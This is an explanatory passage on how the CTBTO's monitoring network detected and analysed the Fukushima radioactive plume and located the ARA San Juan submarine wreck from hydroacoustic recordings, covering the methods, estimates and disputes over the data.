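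The full result arrives 72 hours after sampling begins, and the station sends preliminary results every two hours during the count, starting at hour 50. This slow procedure lets a station detect about a millionth of a becquerel (Bq) of caesium-137 per cubic metre of air, where one becquerel is one decay per second. At that concentration, a filter that has taken in 20,000 cubic metres of air holds 0.02 Bq, or one decay every 50 seconds. Typical national networks are about a thousand times less sensitive, according to *Xenon-133 and caesium-137 releases into the atmosphere* (Stohl, Seibert and colleagues, 2012).

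Xenon passes through a filter, so some stations have a separate sampler that traps the gas on activated charcoal, purifies it and measures its radioactivity. Each sample takes 12 or 24 hours to collect, and results are available 31 to 48 hours after collection starts. In March 2011 the network had 63 stations with dust samplers and 27 xenon systems, 24 of which were sending data.

The filters also miss most of the iodine, because much of it travels as a gas. European laboratories with charcoal traps found that about 77 per cent of the iodine-131 reaching them from Fukushima was gaseous, so the total in the air was roughly four times what a filter caught. Estimates of thyroid dose based on IMS readings have to correct for this, and the share of gas varies with time and place.

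### The first detection at Takasaki

The nearest IMS radionuclide station was at Takasaki, about 200 kilometres south-west of the plant. CTBTO's *Nuclear Emergency Response* dates the first detection there to 12 March, the day after the earthquake, but the measurements indicate 15 March.

The filter behind the first alarm had collected air from 06:55 UTC on 12 March until the same time on 13 March. It was then left for a day, and the detector began counting on the morning of 14 March. It recorded no artificial radionuclides for 20 hours, and clear peaks of iodine and caesium appeared only in the last four. Material on the filter would have shown up from the start, so the filter was clean and the detector was picking up radiation from contaminated air that had just entered the station. *The CTBT IMS radionuclide network* (Moring, 2021), a retrospective from Finland's National Data Centre,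 puts the plume's arrival between 00:55 and 02:55 UTC on 15 March. The earlier date appears to be the day the filter started collecting.

The winds are consistent with the later date. According to *Levels and effects of radiation exposure due to the accident* (UNSCEAR, 2020), a review by the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation, the releases of 12 March went out over the Pacific and north along the coast, and the plume did not begin to move south until late on 14 March. *Observation results of the Fukushima Daiichi accident at CTBT radionuclide monitoring stations* (Yamamoto, Kijima and Tomita, 2020) also estimates the arrival time from the station's data, and the estimate matches the time of a sudden rise in radiation at a nearby monitoring post.

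The Finnish centre's own reaction shows how easy such data were to misread. At 06:32 UTC on 15 March, Moring told colleagues that the alarms were false. About an hour and a half later, he wrote again to explain that the detector was measuring iodine and caesium in the air around it. The radiation was real, but the concentrations the software had calculated for the filter were meaningless.

Power cuts also stopped the cooling for the station's germanium detector, which has to stay very cold, so the station could not measure the filter that had been collecting as the plume arrived. The operator found with a hand-held meter that this filter was the most radioactive of all, but transport rules did not allow it to be sent to a laboratory. The next filter, which collected until 16 March, gave 15 Bq of iodine-131 and 5.6 Bq of caesium-137 per cubic metre, millions of times the detection limits.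 That result came from a count of only about an hour, with a detector that had not fully recovered.

CTBTO staff had the operator cut the air flow to 300 cubic metres an hour to limit contamination, and told the operator to carry a radiation meter and not to touch the sample. The xenon system was also unreliable. Concentrations reached thousands of becquerels per cubic metre, but the system could measure reliably only up to about 100, and gas that lingered inside it distorted later readings. Stohl and colleagues left all of Takasaki's xenon data out of their calculations.

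The contamination lasted for years. Technicians cleaned the dust equipment in August 2011, replaced part of the detector's shielding in April 2012, and replaced the detector and the rest of its shielding in January 2013. Caesium from the first days was still present in the equipment or the building in 2016, according to the Japan Institute of International Affairs report *CTBT高崎放射性核種観測所の粒子状放射性核種の観測結果* (2016).

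### Around the northern hemisphere

Stations further away received much lower concentrations and could measure them properly. In CTBTO's chronology, the plume reached eastern Russia on 14 March and the west coast of the United States two days later. It had crossed North America by 20 March and reached Iceland on 23 March. This agrees with Yamamoto and colleagues, who found that the material took about 12 days to circle the Northern Hemisphere. By 26 March, traces were detectable throughout the hemisphere.

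Air crosses the equator slowly, so the radioactive material reached the southern hemisphere later. By 13 April, stations in Australia, Fiji, Malaysia and Papua New Guinea had also detected material from the accident. Altogether, more than 40 stations detected it, in about 1,600 samples. Xenon-133 had spread almost evenly across the northern hemisphere by early April, then decayed to normal levels by early June.

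The CTBTO also forecast where the plume would go. Once a day the IDC ran the atmospheric transport model FLEXPART forward from the plant, using past weather and a three-day forecast. The staff did not know how much material was escaping, so they assumed a constant release with the same total as a one-kiloton atmospheric nuclear test. The model ignored radioactive decay and the removal of dust by rain. It could therefore predict roughly when a station would detect material from the plant, but not how much. On 24 March the IAEA supplied an estimate of the release, and the forecasts could then include amounts, according to CTBTO's *International organizations to re-assess nuclear emergency response framework*.

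CTBTO describes the forecasts as "95% correct" because the radioactive material mostly reached stations within hours of the predicted time. It does not define the percentage, so the figure is hard to compare with other models' performance. Stoehlker and colleagues make the weaker claim that the predicted plume agreed with the detections. By early April the material was so widespread that further forecasts added little.

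The accident interfered with the network's main task of detecting nuclear tests. Radioactive xenon is normally below a thousandth of a becquerel per cubic metre of air, but levels outside Japan peaked at 0.1 to 1 Bq, so a small underground test that leaked a little xenon during those weeks would have been harder to notice.

### Telling a reactor from a bomb

In March 2011, analysts knew that the radioactive material came from Fukushima. But when a station detects caesium or xenon and no accident has been announced, they compare the amounts of different radionuclides to judge whether a nuclear test could have produced them.

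The ratio of caesium-134 to caesium-137 is especially useful for distinguishing a reactor release from bomb debris. Splitting uranium or plutonium atoms produces caesium-137 in both reactors and bombs. Caesium-134 forms in quantity only when ordinary caesium-133 absorbs a neutron, and caesium-133 builds up gradually as other fission products, including xenon-133, decay. Fuel spends years in a reactor, which allows time for both steps. A bomb's neutrons are gone in a fraction of a second, before much caesium-133 exists, so a bomb produces caesium-137 with almost no caesium-134.

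The ratio of caesium-134 to caesium-137 at Takasaki held steady at close to 1, clear evidence of reactor fuel. After Chernobyl it had been 0.5 to 0.6. Because the ratio rises as fuel is used, it can also help distinguish one reactor from another. UNSCEAR describes how researchers traced deposits along the coast north of the plant to Unit 1 because their ratio was slightly lower.

The same ratio distinguishes fresh material from old fallout. Wind regularly lifts soil containing caesium-137 from Chernobyl and Cold War weapons tests. Half of any caesium-134 decays in about two years, compared with 30 years for caesium-137. By 2011 Chernobyl's caesium-134 had gone through twelve half-lives, which left less than one part in four thousand, so any appreciable amount of caesium-134 had to be recent.

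If only xenon escapes from an underground test, analysts compare the amounts of its different forms. The IMS measures four, with half-lives between nine hours and twelve days. The short-lived forms make up a large share of the xenon from a fresh explosion. In a running reactor, the longer-lived forms accumulate, while neutrons destroy much of the xenon-135, which has the nine-hour half-life. The difference fades as the gas ages. Some plants that make medical isotopes also release a mixture closer to a bomb's, because they irradiate uranium for only a few days.

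Xenon ratios can also be used to estimate when fission took place. Once the gas has separated from the iodine that produces it, the amount of xenon-133 relative to xenon-131m halves about every nine days. On 8 and 9 April 2013, nearly two months after North Korea's third nuclear test, the Takasaki station detected unusual amounts of both isotopes. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency used their ratio to estimate when the fission had occurred, as its *Detection of radionuclides from the third nuclear test ban by North Korea* explains.

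Radionuclides in air samples are less reliable evidence of a damaged reactor's condition, because they show only what has escaped. Stoehlker and colleagues concluded from the early appearance of tellurium-132 in the Fukushima samples that the fuel had exceeded 1,000 degrees Celsius soon after the tsunami. But Lars-Erik De Geer, a Swedish defence scientist with access to the data, inferred in the first week that a large meltdown had not yet occurred, because elements such as zirconium and barium were scarce. All three cores had in fact suffered severe damage. Zirconium and barium do not vaporise easily, and most of what melted stayed inside.

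### Working back to the size of the release

Nobody could measure the gas and dust as they left the plant, so scientists have had to calculate the release from measurements taken elsewhere. Dozens of papers have used IMS data on the Fukushima accident, and Kalinowski (2023), in *Review on the Use of IMS Radionuclide Observations for Scientific Studies*, found that calculating the release was the most common use. Researchers can get the data after signing a cost-free confidentiality agreement with the CTBTO.

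The calculation by Stohl and colleagues divided 10 March to 20 April into 324 periods of three hours. They also divided the air above the plant into three layers, because winds differ with height. This gave 972 unknown releases. Each measurement is a weighted sum of them:

*y*ᵢ = Σⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ *x*ⱼ

Here *y*ᵢ is measurement *i*, *x*ⱼ is the amount released in period and layer *j*, and the weight *M*ᵢⱼ is how much one unit of that release would add to the measurement. They found the weights by running FLEXPART 972 times. Each run released a million virtual particles in one period and layer and followed them through the recorded weather.

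Suppose, for illustration, that there were two releases, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and two stations. The model weights the releases by 2 and 1 at the first station and by 1 and 3 at the second, and the stations measure 80 and 90. Then 2*x*₁ + *x*₂ = 80 and *x*₁ + 3*x*₂ = 90, so the releases were 30 and 20. If the wind had carried the second release away from both stations, its weights would have been zero, and no calculation could have recovered its size from these measurements.

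Much of Fukushima's release did blow out to sea, and the stations were few. Stohl and colleagues therefore started with a prior estimate, meaning a first guess made without the measurements they were about to fit. They based it on the amount of each radionuclide in the fuel, pressure records, and the times of venting and explosions. Then they looked for the set of releases that made this quantity as small as possible:

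*J* = Σᵢ (*y*ᵢ − Σⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ *x*ⱼ)² / *σ*ᵢ² + Σⱼ (*x*ⱼ − *a*ⱼ)² / *τ*ⱼ² + *S*

The first sum grows as the calculated readings move away from the measured ones, and the second as the releases move away from their prior values *a*ⱼ. The uncertainties *σ*ᵢ and *τ*ⱼ set the weight of each difference. *S* penalises corrections that change sharply between periods, with a lighter penalty around known explosions. For a single release with a prior of 20 ± 10 and measurements implying 40 ± 10, the best value without *S* would be 30. If the measurement uncertainty were ± 20, the best value would be 24, closer to the prior.

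For xenon-133, they used 906 measurements, mostly from the IMS, and estimated a total release of 15.3 exabecquerels (EBq, a billion billion becquerels), with a range of 12.2 to 18.3. This was more than the 12.4 EBq they calculated was in the reactors at shutdown. They attributed most of the excess to iodine-133 in the fuel, which decays into xenon-133 within days. The result depended little on the prior, since multiplying the prior by five raised the total by only a quarter.

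The caesium-137 release was harder to estimate because rain washes caesium out of the air, and small errors in the modelled rain lead to large errors in the calculated concentrations on the other side of the Pacific. IMS data alone were not enough, so Stohl and colleagues added other stations and about 1,500 daily measurements of fallout in Japan. They estimated a total release of 36.6 petabecquerels (1 PBq is a million billion becquerels), about 43 per cent of Chernobyl's, with a range of 20.1 to 53.1 PBq. Multiplying the prior estimate of emissions by five raised this total by 79 per cent. The total also depended on which air measurements they used, rising to about 55 PBq with only those from outside Japan and falling to about 22 PBq with only the Japanese ones.

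Later work favours a lower figure. UNSCEAR considers that the caesium-137 release was generally between 6 and 20 PBq, and uses 10 PBq in its dose calculations. Its preferred estimate draws on far more data from Japan, including hourly concentrations that researchers recovered from the filter tapes of air-pollution monitors. *Analysis of Radionuclide Releases from the Fukushima Dai-ichi Nuclear Power Plant Accident* (Achim, Monfort and colleagues, 2014) also arrives at about 10 PBq using detections by the CTBTO's network, so detections at distant stations do not by themselves imply a high total.

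Stohl and colleagues found that caesium releases dropped sharply when workers began spraying water on the spent-fuel pool of Unit 4, and suggested that the pool had contributed. UNSCEAR instead attributes the releases to the reactors of Units 1 to 3.

UNSCEAR states that essentially the whole xenon inventory would have escaped. Yet a table in *Comparaison entre les principales caractéristiques des conséquences des accidents nucléaires* (2021), which the French nuclear safety authority, ASNR, adapted from UNSCEAR's report, gives a release of 7.3 EBq, or about 61 per cent of the inventory. Radioactive decay may explain the difference. Xenon-133 has a half-life of 5.25 days, so if all 12 EBq present at shutdown had stayed in the reactors for three and a half days, only about 7.6 EBq would have been left to escape. Stohl and colleagues corrected their figures for decay back to the time of the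 earthquake.

| Estimate | Xenon-133 (EBq) | Caesium-137 (PBq) |
|---|---|---|
| Stohl and colleagues, prior | 12.4 | 21.5 |
| Stohl and colleagues, result | 15.3 (12.2–18.3) | 36.6 (20.1–53.1) |
| Achim and colleagues | about 6 | about 10 |
| UNSCEAR | essentially all | 6–20 (10 used for doses) |
| ASNR, adapted from UNSCEAR | 7.3 | about 10 |

### The dispute over access

During the first week, the CTBTO sent its member states detailed radionuclide readings every day, but the public could not see them. Butler explained in *Radiation Data from Japanese Disaster Starts to Filter out*, a report for *Nature*, that the organisation could publish radionuclide data about nuclear tests but had no mandate to do so for reactor accidents. The organisation's website, however, listed the tracking of such accidents among the network's civil benefits.

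De Geer, who had once led the CTBTO's radionuclide development unit, told Butler that "all this should be totally open". He said some member states wanted all the data kept secret, and that even releasing data for tsunami warnings had taken years of discussion. He thought Swedish law allowed Sweden to do as it liked with the data it received, but called the data's confidentiality a "grey zone".

On 17 March the IAEA and the World Health Organization (WHO) asked for the data. The next day the CTBTO confirmed that it was sharing its readings and analyses with both, according to the AFP report *Nuclear specialists share Japan radioactivity data* (2011). A senior IAEA official later said that his agency had the data "within the first hour of the accident". But the CTBTO said it started sharing in response to the 17 March requests, and the plume took days to reach an IMS station.

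Sharing the data with two agencies did not make it public, and some governments decided to publish it themselves. Columbia Journalism Review's *Nuclear knowledge* (2013), by a former CTBTO press officer, describes how Austria decided to publish after what its director for disarmament, Alexander Kmentt, called "a very short discussion". Its weather service put data and forecasts online and received hundreds of thousands of visits. Germany and the Philippines followed. In Japan, JIIA published Takasaki's dust readings from shortly after the accident, with the Foreign Ministry's permission. Inquiries to Germany's radiation protection office rose from about 30,000 a day to 1.3 million, and more than 600 news outlets cited the CTBTO's data.

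Kmentt accepted a need for secrecy about a suspected nuclear test, but thought informing the public mattered far more in a nuclear disaster. This distinction is sensible because reactor data reveal little about a state's ability to detect or hide tests. The risk of error was a better reason for caution. An inexperienced reader could have mistaken the first Takasaki results for real concentrations on a filter, and readers might have assumed that any detection meant danger. A public update of 25 March, *Accident in the Japanese NPP Fukushima* (2011), had to explain that it did not.

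Even experts published estimates that now look wrong. On 22 March the Austrian weather service estimated from CTBTO measurements that 66 PBq of caesium-137 had escaped in four days, more than six times the total that UNSCEAR now uses. Keeping the data secret would not have prevented such mistakes, because experts in member states had the data anyway. Publication let other scientists check their estimates.

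### Arrangements for the next accident

The lasting reform came in 2012, when the CTBTO formally joined the Inter-Agency Committee on Radiological and Nuclear Emergencies. The committee, which the IAEA coordinates, was set up after Chernobyl, and its members maintain a joint plan that sets out what each organisation does in an accident. The CTBTO had cooperated with several of these members in 2011 without belonging to the committee.

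On 30 June 2016 the CTBTO and the IAEA signed a further practical arrangement to speed up the exchange of information. Under the joint plan, the CTBTO provides dust and xenon readings in an emergency and confirms when stations have detected nothing, which helps show where a plume has not gone. Afterwards it supplies measured concentrations and advice on how the material spread (CTBTO, 2016).

These arrangements remove the need to improvise a legal basis during an accident, but unlike the tsunami agreements, they do not send data directly to national warning centres. According to Moring, National Data Centres receive IMS data in a nuclear emergency for verifying the treaty, and the lawful way to use the data for disaster response is through the IAEA. As the CTBTO describes them, neither the joint plan nor the 2016 arrangement guarantees public access to the readings. A government that wants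 its citizens to see them may still have to make that decision itself, as Austria did.

### Evacuation near the plant and advice abroad

The data came too late for the most urgent decisions. Late on 11 March, Japan ordered everyone within 3 kilometres of the plant to leave, and on 12 March it extended the order to 20 kilometres. The plume did not reach Takasaki until the morning of 15 March, Japanese time. That day the government told people between 20 and 30 kilometres away to stay indoors.

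Earlier readings would not have helped much either. Japan had only two IMS radionuclide stations, Takasaki and distant Okinawa, and each filter gives only a daily average. On 15 March the plume swung from south to north-west within hours. Rain and perhaps snow then brought down the caesium that caused the heaviest contamination, north-west of the plant. The CTBTO's forecasts could not show this because they left out the effect of rain and used weather data on a one-degree grid. One degree is about 110 kilometres from north to south, more than twice the width of the evacuation zone, which extended 20 kilometres from the plant.

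People near the plant needed readings from many local instruments, but most of the automatic monitors in Fukushima Prefecture had lost power or communications, so teams took measurements with portable meters and from cars. These surveys found contaminated areas outside the 20-kilometre zone, and most residents of those areas left between April and June. Columbia Journalism Review notes that some evacuees had fled north along the path of the plume, and that critics accused the Japanese government of withholding information that could have kept them out of its path.

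The data gave authorities far from Japan good grounds for telling people they did not need protection. The stations measured even minute amounts of radioactivity, so their readings could show that levels outside Japan were far below those that could harm health. The readings also reached people outside the countries that published them. Vietnamese media, for example, regularly reported readings from the IMS station at Tanay in the Philippines.

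At a meeting in Vienna a year later, officials praised this contribution. Maria Neira of the WHO said the data had been crucial in giving the public accurate information on health. Japan had made a voluntary payment to improve the CTBTO's plume modelling, and its ambassador said the data had shown member states that levels were harmless. Michael Staudinger, Austria's representative to the World Meteorological Organization, valued the network's technical independence. These statements come from *One year after Fukushima* (2012), the CTBTO's account of an event it hosted, and none of them identifies a decision that the data changed. Europe had its own informal network of more than 150 samplers, so the IMS probably mattered more in places with few instruments.

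The accident increased governments' use of the network. The CTBTO reported that 120 member states were using its data in March 2011 and 130 in April. The figures are round, and requesting free data takes a government little effort, but they suggest that some states started using a service they had ignored. The case for joining the treaty changed less, because Austria's forecasts were on a public website, where people in India and Pakistan could read them as easily as anyone in a member state.

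## The submarine ARA San Juan: locating a loss by underwater sound

On 8 November 2017 the Argentine navy submarine ARA San Juan left Ushuaia, near the southern tip of South America, for its home port of Mar del Plata, about 2,000 kilometres away. It last contacted its base at about 10:30 UTC on 15 November, from some 600 kilometres east of the Argentine coast. All 44 people on board died, and searchers found the wreck a year later.

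The CTBTO's tsunami agreements and its part in the joint plan for nuclear accidents did not cover missing vessels. However, Argentina was a member state, so it had a right to everything the hydrophone stations had recorded that day.

### Eight days to a position

A short, sharp sound reached the hydrophones at Ascension Island, in the central Atlantic, at about 14:58 UTC on 15 November, and those at the Crozet Islands, in the southern Indian Ocean, at about 15:20. The recordings went to Vienna as usual, but the IDC's software did not list an event. The software is designed to detect nuclear explosions with few false alarms, so it rejects most other sounds.

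*CTBTO's Data and Analysis Pertaining to the Search for the Missing Argentine Submarine ARA San Juan* (Nielsen, 2021) describes how CTBTO staff began a special search of the recordings on 20 November. They did not know whether the submarine had made any sound that could carry so far, or how it would appear in the data. They calculated the direction of every signal at the two stations from 15 to 21 November and kept those that could have come from the submarine's route. One pair stood out because the signals had similar frequencies and their bearings crossed near the San Juan's last known position. The CTBTO's senior analysts then confirmed the result with their standard tools.

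Early on 23 November the CTBTO informed Argentina's ambassador in Vienna, Rafael Grossi, later head of the IAEA. The Argentine Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Minister Faurie on the situation of the ARA San Juan Submarine* (2017) confirms that he passed the news to Buenos Aires that morning. The navy received it at 10:15 local time and announced it the same day, according to El Marplatense's *La anomalía hidroacústica se corresponde con una explosión* (2017). The navy's spokesman said the news matched information the United States had supplied the day before.

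Lassina Zerbo, by then head of the CTBTO, also published the time and coordinates on Twitter on 23 November, as El Marplatense's *El lugar y la hora exacta de la explosión* (2017) reports. The organisation published its main result within hours of telling the government concerned, whereas in 2011 the public had to rely on individual governments to release the Fukushima readings.

Eight days is a long time in a search for survivors. Five of them passed before staff began searching the recordings, which took about three days. CTBTO (2017) explained that the oceans are noisy, that the signal was much smaller than those the network is designed to detect, and that staff had to sort through many thousands of possible signals, in some cases with new software.

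The CTBTO had certified the Crozet station only in June 2017, as the last of the eleven hydroacoustic stations. Without it, analysts would have had no second bearing, because the island of South Georgia blocks the path to Diego Garcia, the next hydrophone station.

### From two recordings to a point on the map

The analysts had a bearing and an arrival time from each of two stations. They used these four measurements to estimate three unknowns, the latitude and longitude of the source and the time of the sound.

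The French National Data Centre also analysed the recordings. Vergoz, Cansi and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Hydroacoustic Signals*, put the paths at 6,035 kilometres to Ascension and 7,760 kilometres to Crozet. In the deep sound channel, sound travels at about 1.48 kilometres per second, so the journeys take

6,035 / 1.48 ≈ 4,078 seconds, or 68 minutes, and

7,760 / 1.48 ≈ 5,243 seconds, or 87 minutes.

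A sound made at 13:51 would therefore arrive at about 14:59 and 15:18, close to the observed times. An analyst who does not know when the sound was made can still use the difference between the two arrival times. Here, the 19-minute difference means the source was about 1,725 kilometres nearer to Ascension than to Crozet. All the points that fit this description form a curve on the map, and the bearings show roughly where on it the source was.

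Bearings locate a source much less precisely than arrival times do. An error of one second in an arrival time corresponds to about 1.5 kilometres. An error of half a degree in the bearing at Ascension shifts the line sideways by about 45 kilometres at a distance of 6,035 kilometres, allowing for the Earth's curvature. Half a degree is a realistic error, since seabed and water conditions can bend the sound's path by that much.

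The speed of sound is also uncertain, and accurate clocks do not reduce this uncertainty. Vergoz and colleagues allow for an error of 5 metres per second, which changes the travel time over the path to Ascension by about 14 seconds, equivalent to 20 kilometres.

To combine the measurements, the IDC's software uses the same kind of weighted sum as the calculation of the Fukushima release. It starts with a trial position **x** and time *t*₀ and adjusts them to make this as small as possible:

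Σᵢ (*t*ᵢ − *t*₀ − *T*ᵢ(**x**))² / *σ*ₜ² + Σᵢ (*θ*ᵢ − *Θ*ᵢ(**x**))² / *σ*_θ²

*t*ᵢ and *θ*ᵢ are the arrival time and bearing measured at station *i*. *T*ᵢ and *Θ*ᵢ are the travel time and bearing expected for a source at **x**. The two *σ* values are the assumed errors.

This gave a position of 46.12° south, 59.69° west. The software also calculates an error ellipse, an area that should contain the true position nine times out of ten. The ellipse was 974 kilometres long and 44 kilometres wide. It covered 33,659 square kilometres, slightly more than Belgium.

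The stations' positions made the ellipse long. From the San Juan's position, Ascension lies to the north-east and Crozet to the south-east. Moving the source north brings it closer to Ascension and further from Crozet, which changes the difference in arrival times, so the times fix the north–south position well. Moving it east brings it closer to both stations, by about 78 kilometres each for a source 100 kilometres further east along the curve. A sound made there 53 seconds later would reach both stations at the same times as before, so only the bearings, which were imprecise, could distinguish the two positions.

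Fixing the time of the event would therefore also fix its east–west position, and a seismometer made this possible. Some of the sound entered the seabed and travelled through the rock to Tornquist, an Argentine station outside the IMS, which recorded a weak wave at 13:53:12. Tornquist is less than 1,000 kilometres away and roughly north of the source, so the wave's travel time hardly depended on how far east the source was. Adding this recording shrank the ellipse to 748 square kilometres, reaching 19 kilometres from its centre along its length and 12 across its width. A second seismometer, at Mount Kent in the Falkland Islands, also recorded the event, but the signal was too faint to improve the position much.

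Zerbo announced the improvement on 28 November and wrote that the search teams were in the right place, according to El Marplatense's *Submarino* (2017). The best estimate had moved by only about 3 kilometres, so the seismic data mainly gave the searchers reason to trust it.

The wreck was 19.8 kilometres from the first estimate and 19.0 from the second. It was inside the large ellipse but about 3 kilometres outside the small one, so a search confined to the small ellipse would have missed it. A 90 per cent ellipse should exclude the true location one time in ten, so a single miss is little evidence that the ellipse was too small. But the IDC sets the assumed errors in advance and does not adjust them to how well the measurements fit, so an ellipse can be too small if, for example, the assumed speed of sound is wrong.

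### A depth charge and some indirect sound

On 1 December the Argentine navy tested the method by dropping a depth charge from an aircraft north-east of the submarine's last known position. The charge, equivalent to 102 kilograms of TNT, exploded about 30 metres down, and both hydrophone stations recorded it clearly. Using the hydrophones alone, the CTBTO estimated a location 39 kilometres from the announced drop point, almost directly east. The seismometers did not detect the charge, so the test could not show how much they helped.

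An error of 39 kilometres is small at a range of more than 6,000, and the test showed that the two stations could locate a known source in this part of the ocean. But the error could not simply be used to correct the San Juan estimate, because the depth charge estimate was too far east, while the San Juan estimate was mainly too far south. Subtracting the depth charge error would have put the San Juan estimate about 40 kilometres from the wreck instead of 20.

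A better use of the depth charge was to measure the speed of sound. The charge exploded about 42 kilometres from where the submarine lay, so sound from the two events travelled to each station by almost the same route. Vergoz and colleagues analysed the events together, using seven arrival times to solve for six unknowns. These were the sound speed on each route, the latitude, longitude and time of the San Juan event, and the time of the depth charge, which the navy had not recorded precisely.

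Three of those times came from indirect sound. In the 15 minutes after the direct signal, the hydrophones picked up more than a dozen weaker arrivals that had bounced off islands, underwater mountains and the edge of the South American continental shelf. Each reflection gives another distance to the source, provided the analyst knows where the sound bounced. The French team chose two small reflectors because sound could have bounced anywhere along a long slope. Their estimated location was 3.5 kilometres from the wreck. In the later journal version, Vergoz, Cansi and colleagues (2021) report that the indirect sound reduced the area of the error ellipse by a factor of 100.

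David Dall'Osto of the University of Washington got closer still, to within 1 kilometre, by using sound whose path the seabed had bent. Sound changes speed as the water gets shallower along a continental slope, so a path that runs beside the slope can curve and reach a station from a different direction. Dall'Osto (2019), in *Reducing ambiguity in hydroacoustic triangulation through consideration of three-dimensional propagation features*, calculated one such path to Ascension and treated the sound arriving along it as a recording from a third, "virtual" station. This gave him three arrival times, which are enough to fix both the position and the time of a sound.

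*Seismic and Hydroacoustic Observations from Recent Small Underwater Events* (Heyburn, 2019) separately estimates the submarine's location using standard methods at AWE Blacknest, a British centre for monitoring nuclear tests. The published coordinates are about 11 kilometres from the wreck.

| Estimate | Evidence used | Distance from wreck |
|---|---|---|
| CTBTO, first estimate | Two hydrophone stations | 19.8 km |
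| CTBTO, second estimate | The same, plus the Tornquist seismometer | 19.0 km |
| Heyburn | Standard methods | about 11 km |
| Vergoz and colleagues | Hydrophones, two reflections, depth charge | 3.5 km |
| Dall'Osto | Hydrophones, one path bent by the seabed | within 1 km |

The last three estimates date from 2019, when the wreck's position was already known. Their methods involve choices, such as which reflections to trust, and it is easier to choose well when the answer is known. The methods would need to succeed on an event whose position was unknown to the analysts before anyone could rely on an accuracy of a kilometre or so. Still, the recordings existed in November 2017 and the depth-charge data two weeks later, so a better estimate was probably possible before the main search of the seabed began.

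The Crozet hydrophones also recorded a faint, still unexplained signal about 20 minutes before the main one, from a direction 16 degrees further south. Nielsen suggests that some of the sound entered the seasonal sea ice around Antarctica, where it would travel more than twice as fast as in water, and then re-entered the ocean. Calculated travel times fit this explanation, but research was continuing.

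### Explosion or implosion

On 23 November the navy told the families that the sound was "consistent with an explosion", according to the Associated Press's *Sound heard in Argentine sub search comes from explosion*. The CTBTO was more cautious, saying that the signal shared some characteristics with underwater explosions but declining to estimate its size or say that it came from the submarine.

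Explosions and implosions are hard to tell apart because both can produce a double pulse. An underwater explosion creates a bubble of hot gas, which expands too far, collapses under the pressure of the water and rebounds, sending out a second pulse. A submarine implodes when it sinks so deep that the water crushes its hull. Water then rushes in and compresses the trapped air, which also springs back.

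For an explosion, the delay between the pulses depends on the size of the charge and its depth. A standard formula gives the delay *T* in seconds for *W* kilograms of TNT at a depth of *z* metres:

*T* ≈ 2.11 × *W*^(1/3) / (*z* + 10.1)^(5/6)

For 102 kilograms at 30 metres this gives 0.45 seconds, and the hydrophones recorded the same delay from the depth charge. In the signal of 15 November, the second pulse came after about 0.33 seconds. If the source was an explosion, that delay would fit about 110 kilograms of TNT at 50 metres or about 13 tonnes at 400 metres. Because nobody knew the depth, the delay could not give the size of any explosion.

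The loudness of the signal does not establish the size of its source either. The signal from the San Juan was stronger than the one from the depth charge, but Nielsen calculated that sound from a source 300 metres deep reaches Ascension about 15 decibels stronger than sound from an identical source at 50 metres, a factor of about 30 in power. The submarine's signal may have been stronger mainly because its source was deeper.

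The best evidence against an ordinary explosion is that the delay varied with direction. An explosion's bubble pulses equally in all directions, so every station should record the same delay. Vergoz and colleagues measured a delay of 454 milliseconds for the depth charge, to within a millisecond, at both stations and in all the reflections they examined. The delay for the San Juan ranged from 314 to 354 milliseconds. They concluded that the sound came from two separate events, probably implosions, very close together in space and time.

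Two events would have this effect because their sounds travel different distances to each listener. If two parts of a hull collapse one after the other, a listener on the side of the second collapse receives the pulses closer together. A spread of 40 milliseconds corresponds to about 59 metres of travel through water. The two events must then have been at least half that distance apart, or about 30 metres, which is possible in a submarine about 66 metres long.

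The CTBTO's scientists later came to a similar view of the delays. In their 2019 slides, *CTBTO's contribution to the search of the missing Argentine submarine*, Nielsen, Zampolli and colleagues reported the same delay at both stations, as one would expect from a bubble, and drew "no definitive conclusions" about the source. In the 2021 paper, Nielsen reports that the second pulse came slightly earlier at Crozet and that this does not support an underwater explosion. The difference is small, and sound changes as it travels through 7,760 kilometres of ocean, so Nielsen still treats the source as unknown.

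Bruce Rule, a retired acoustic analyst from US naval intelligence, gave a much more detailed account. According to Infodefensa's *The ARA San Juan crew died in 30 milliseconds*, he believed that seawater had damaged the forward batteries, which gave off hydrogen, and that the hydrogen exploded at a depth of 40 metres. In his account, the explosion killed the crew at once but was too weak for the hydrophones to detect. The submarine then sank and imploded at 468 metres, releasing energy equal to about 5.2 tonnes of TNT.

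Rule calculated the depth of the implosion from a pulse rate of 4.68 per second, which is a delay of 0.21 seconds. The CTBTO, however, measured a delay of 0.33 seconds, or about three pulses per second. Rule's first estimate of the depth, which Lawyers, Guns & Money's *ARA San Juan* (2018) reproduced in January 2018, had been 1,275 feet (389 metres). The hydrogen explosion is even less certain because, by his own account, the hydrophones did not record it. He inferred it partly because the crew had released no emergency buoy. The IMS data can neither confirm nor exclude such an explosion.

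Heyburn found too much high-frequency energy in the signal for an earthquake. The wreck was so close to the calculated position that the sound almost certainly came from the San Juan, and a collapsing hull is the most likely source. But the sound came nearly three and a half hours after the last contact. A submarine implodes after it has already sunk too deep, so even a perfect analysis of the sound would not explain why the San Juan sank.

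Evidence about those hours has to come from other sources. An Argentine legislative commission found that water had entered the ventilation system the night before and started a fire in a battery compartment, according to *Ocean Infinity's hunt for the Submarine San Juan* in Marine Technology News. The captain had planned to dive to 40 metres to inspect the damage. The commission also blamed tight budgets and inefficiency in the navy.

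The lawyer for Claudio Villamide, who had commanded the submarine force, cited this uncertainty in court, arguing that nobody could be criminally liable for an event whose scientific cause was unknown (Perfil, *ARA San Juan*, 2026). The court convicted Villamide in July 2026 and gave him a three-year suspended sentence, according to CBS News' *Ex-naval commander convicted over submarine implosion that killed 44 Argentine crew members* (2026). It acquitted three other officers. The court convicted Villamide because he had authorised the voyage although he knew of the submarine's faults (Arias, *ARA San Juan*, 2026), so the conviction did not depend on what the hydrophones recorded.

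### Why the search took another year

El Doce reported that the navy sent ships and aircraft to the CTBTO's position at once and found nothing. The search was difficult because of the depth. The position was near the edge of the continental shelf, where the seabed starts to fall away steeply. Aircraft and ordinary ships cannot see a wreck hundreds of metres down, and finding one requires sonar close to the seabed.

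The size of the search area also mattered. The wreck was within 20 kilometres of the estimate, but searchers in 2017 could not know that and had only the ellipses to guide them. A team that could survey 5 square kilometres of seabed an hour, day and night, would need about 280 days to cover the first ellipse but only six to cover the second. The Tornquist recording therefore made an almost hopeless search manageable, at least in theory. In practice, a team would have to search well beyond the smaller ellipse, and rough ground takes longer to survey because it can hide a wreck from sonar.

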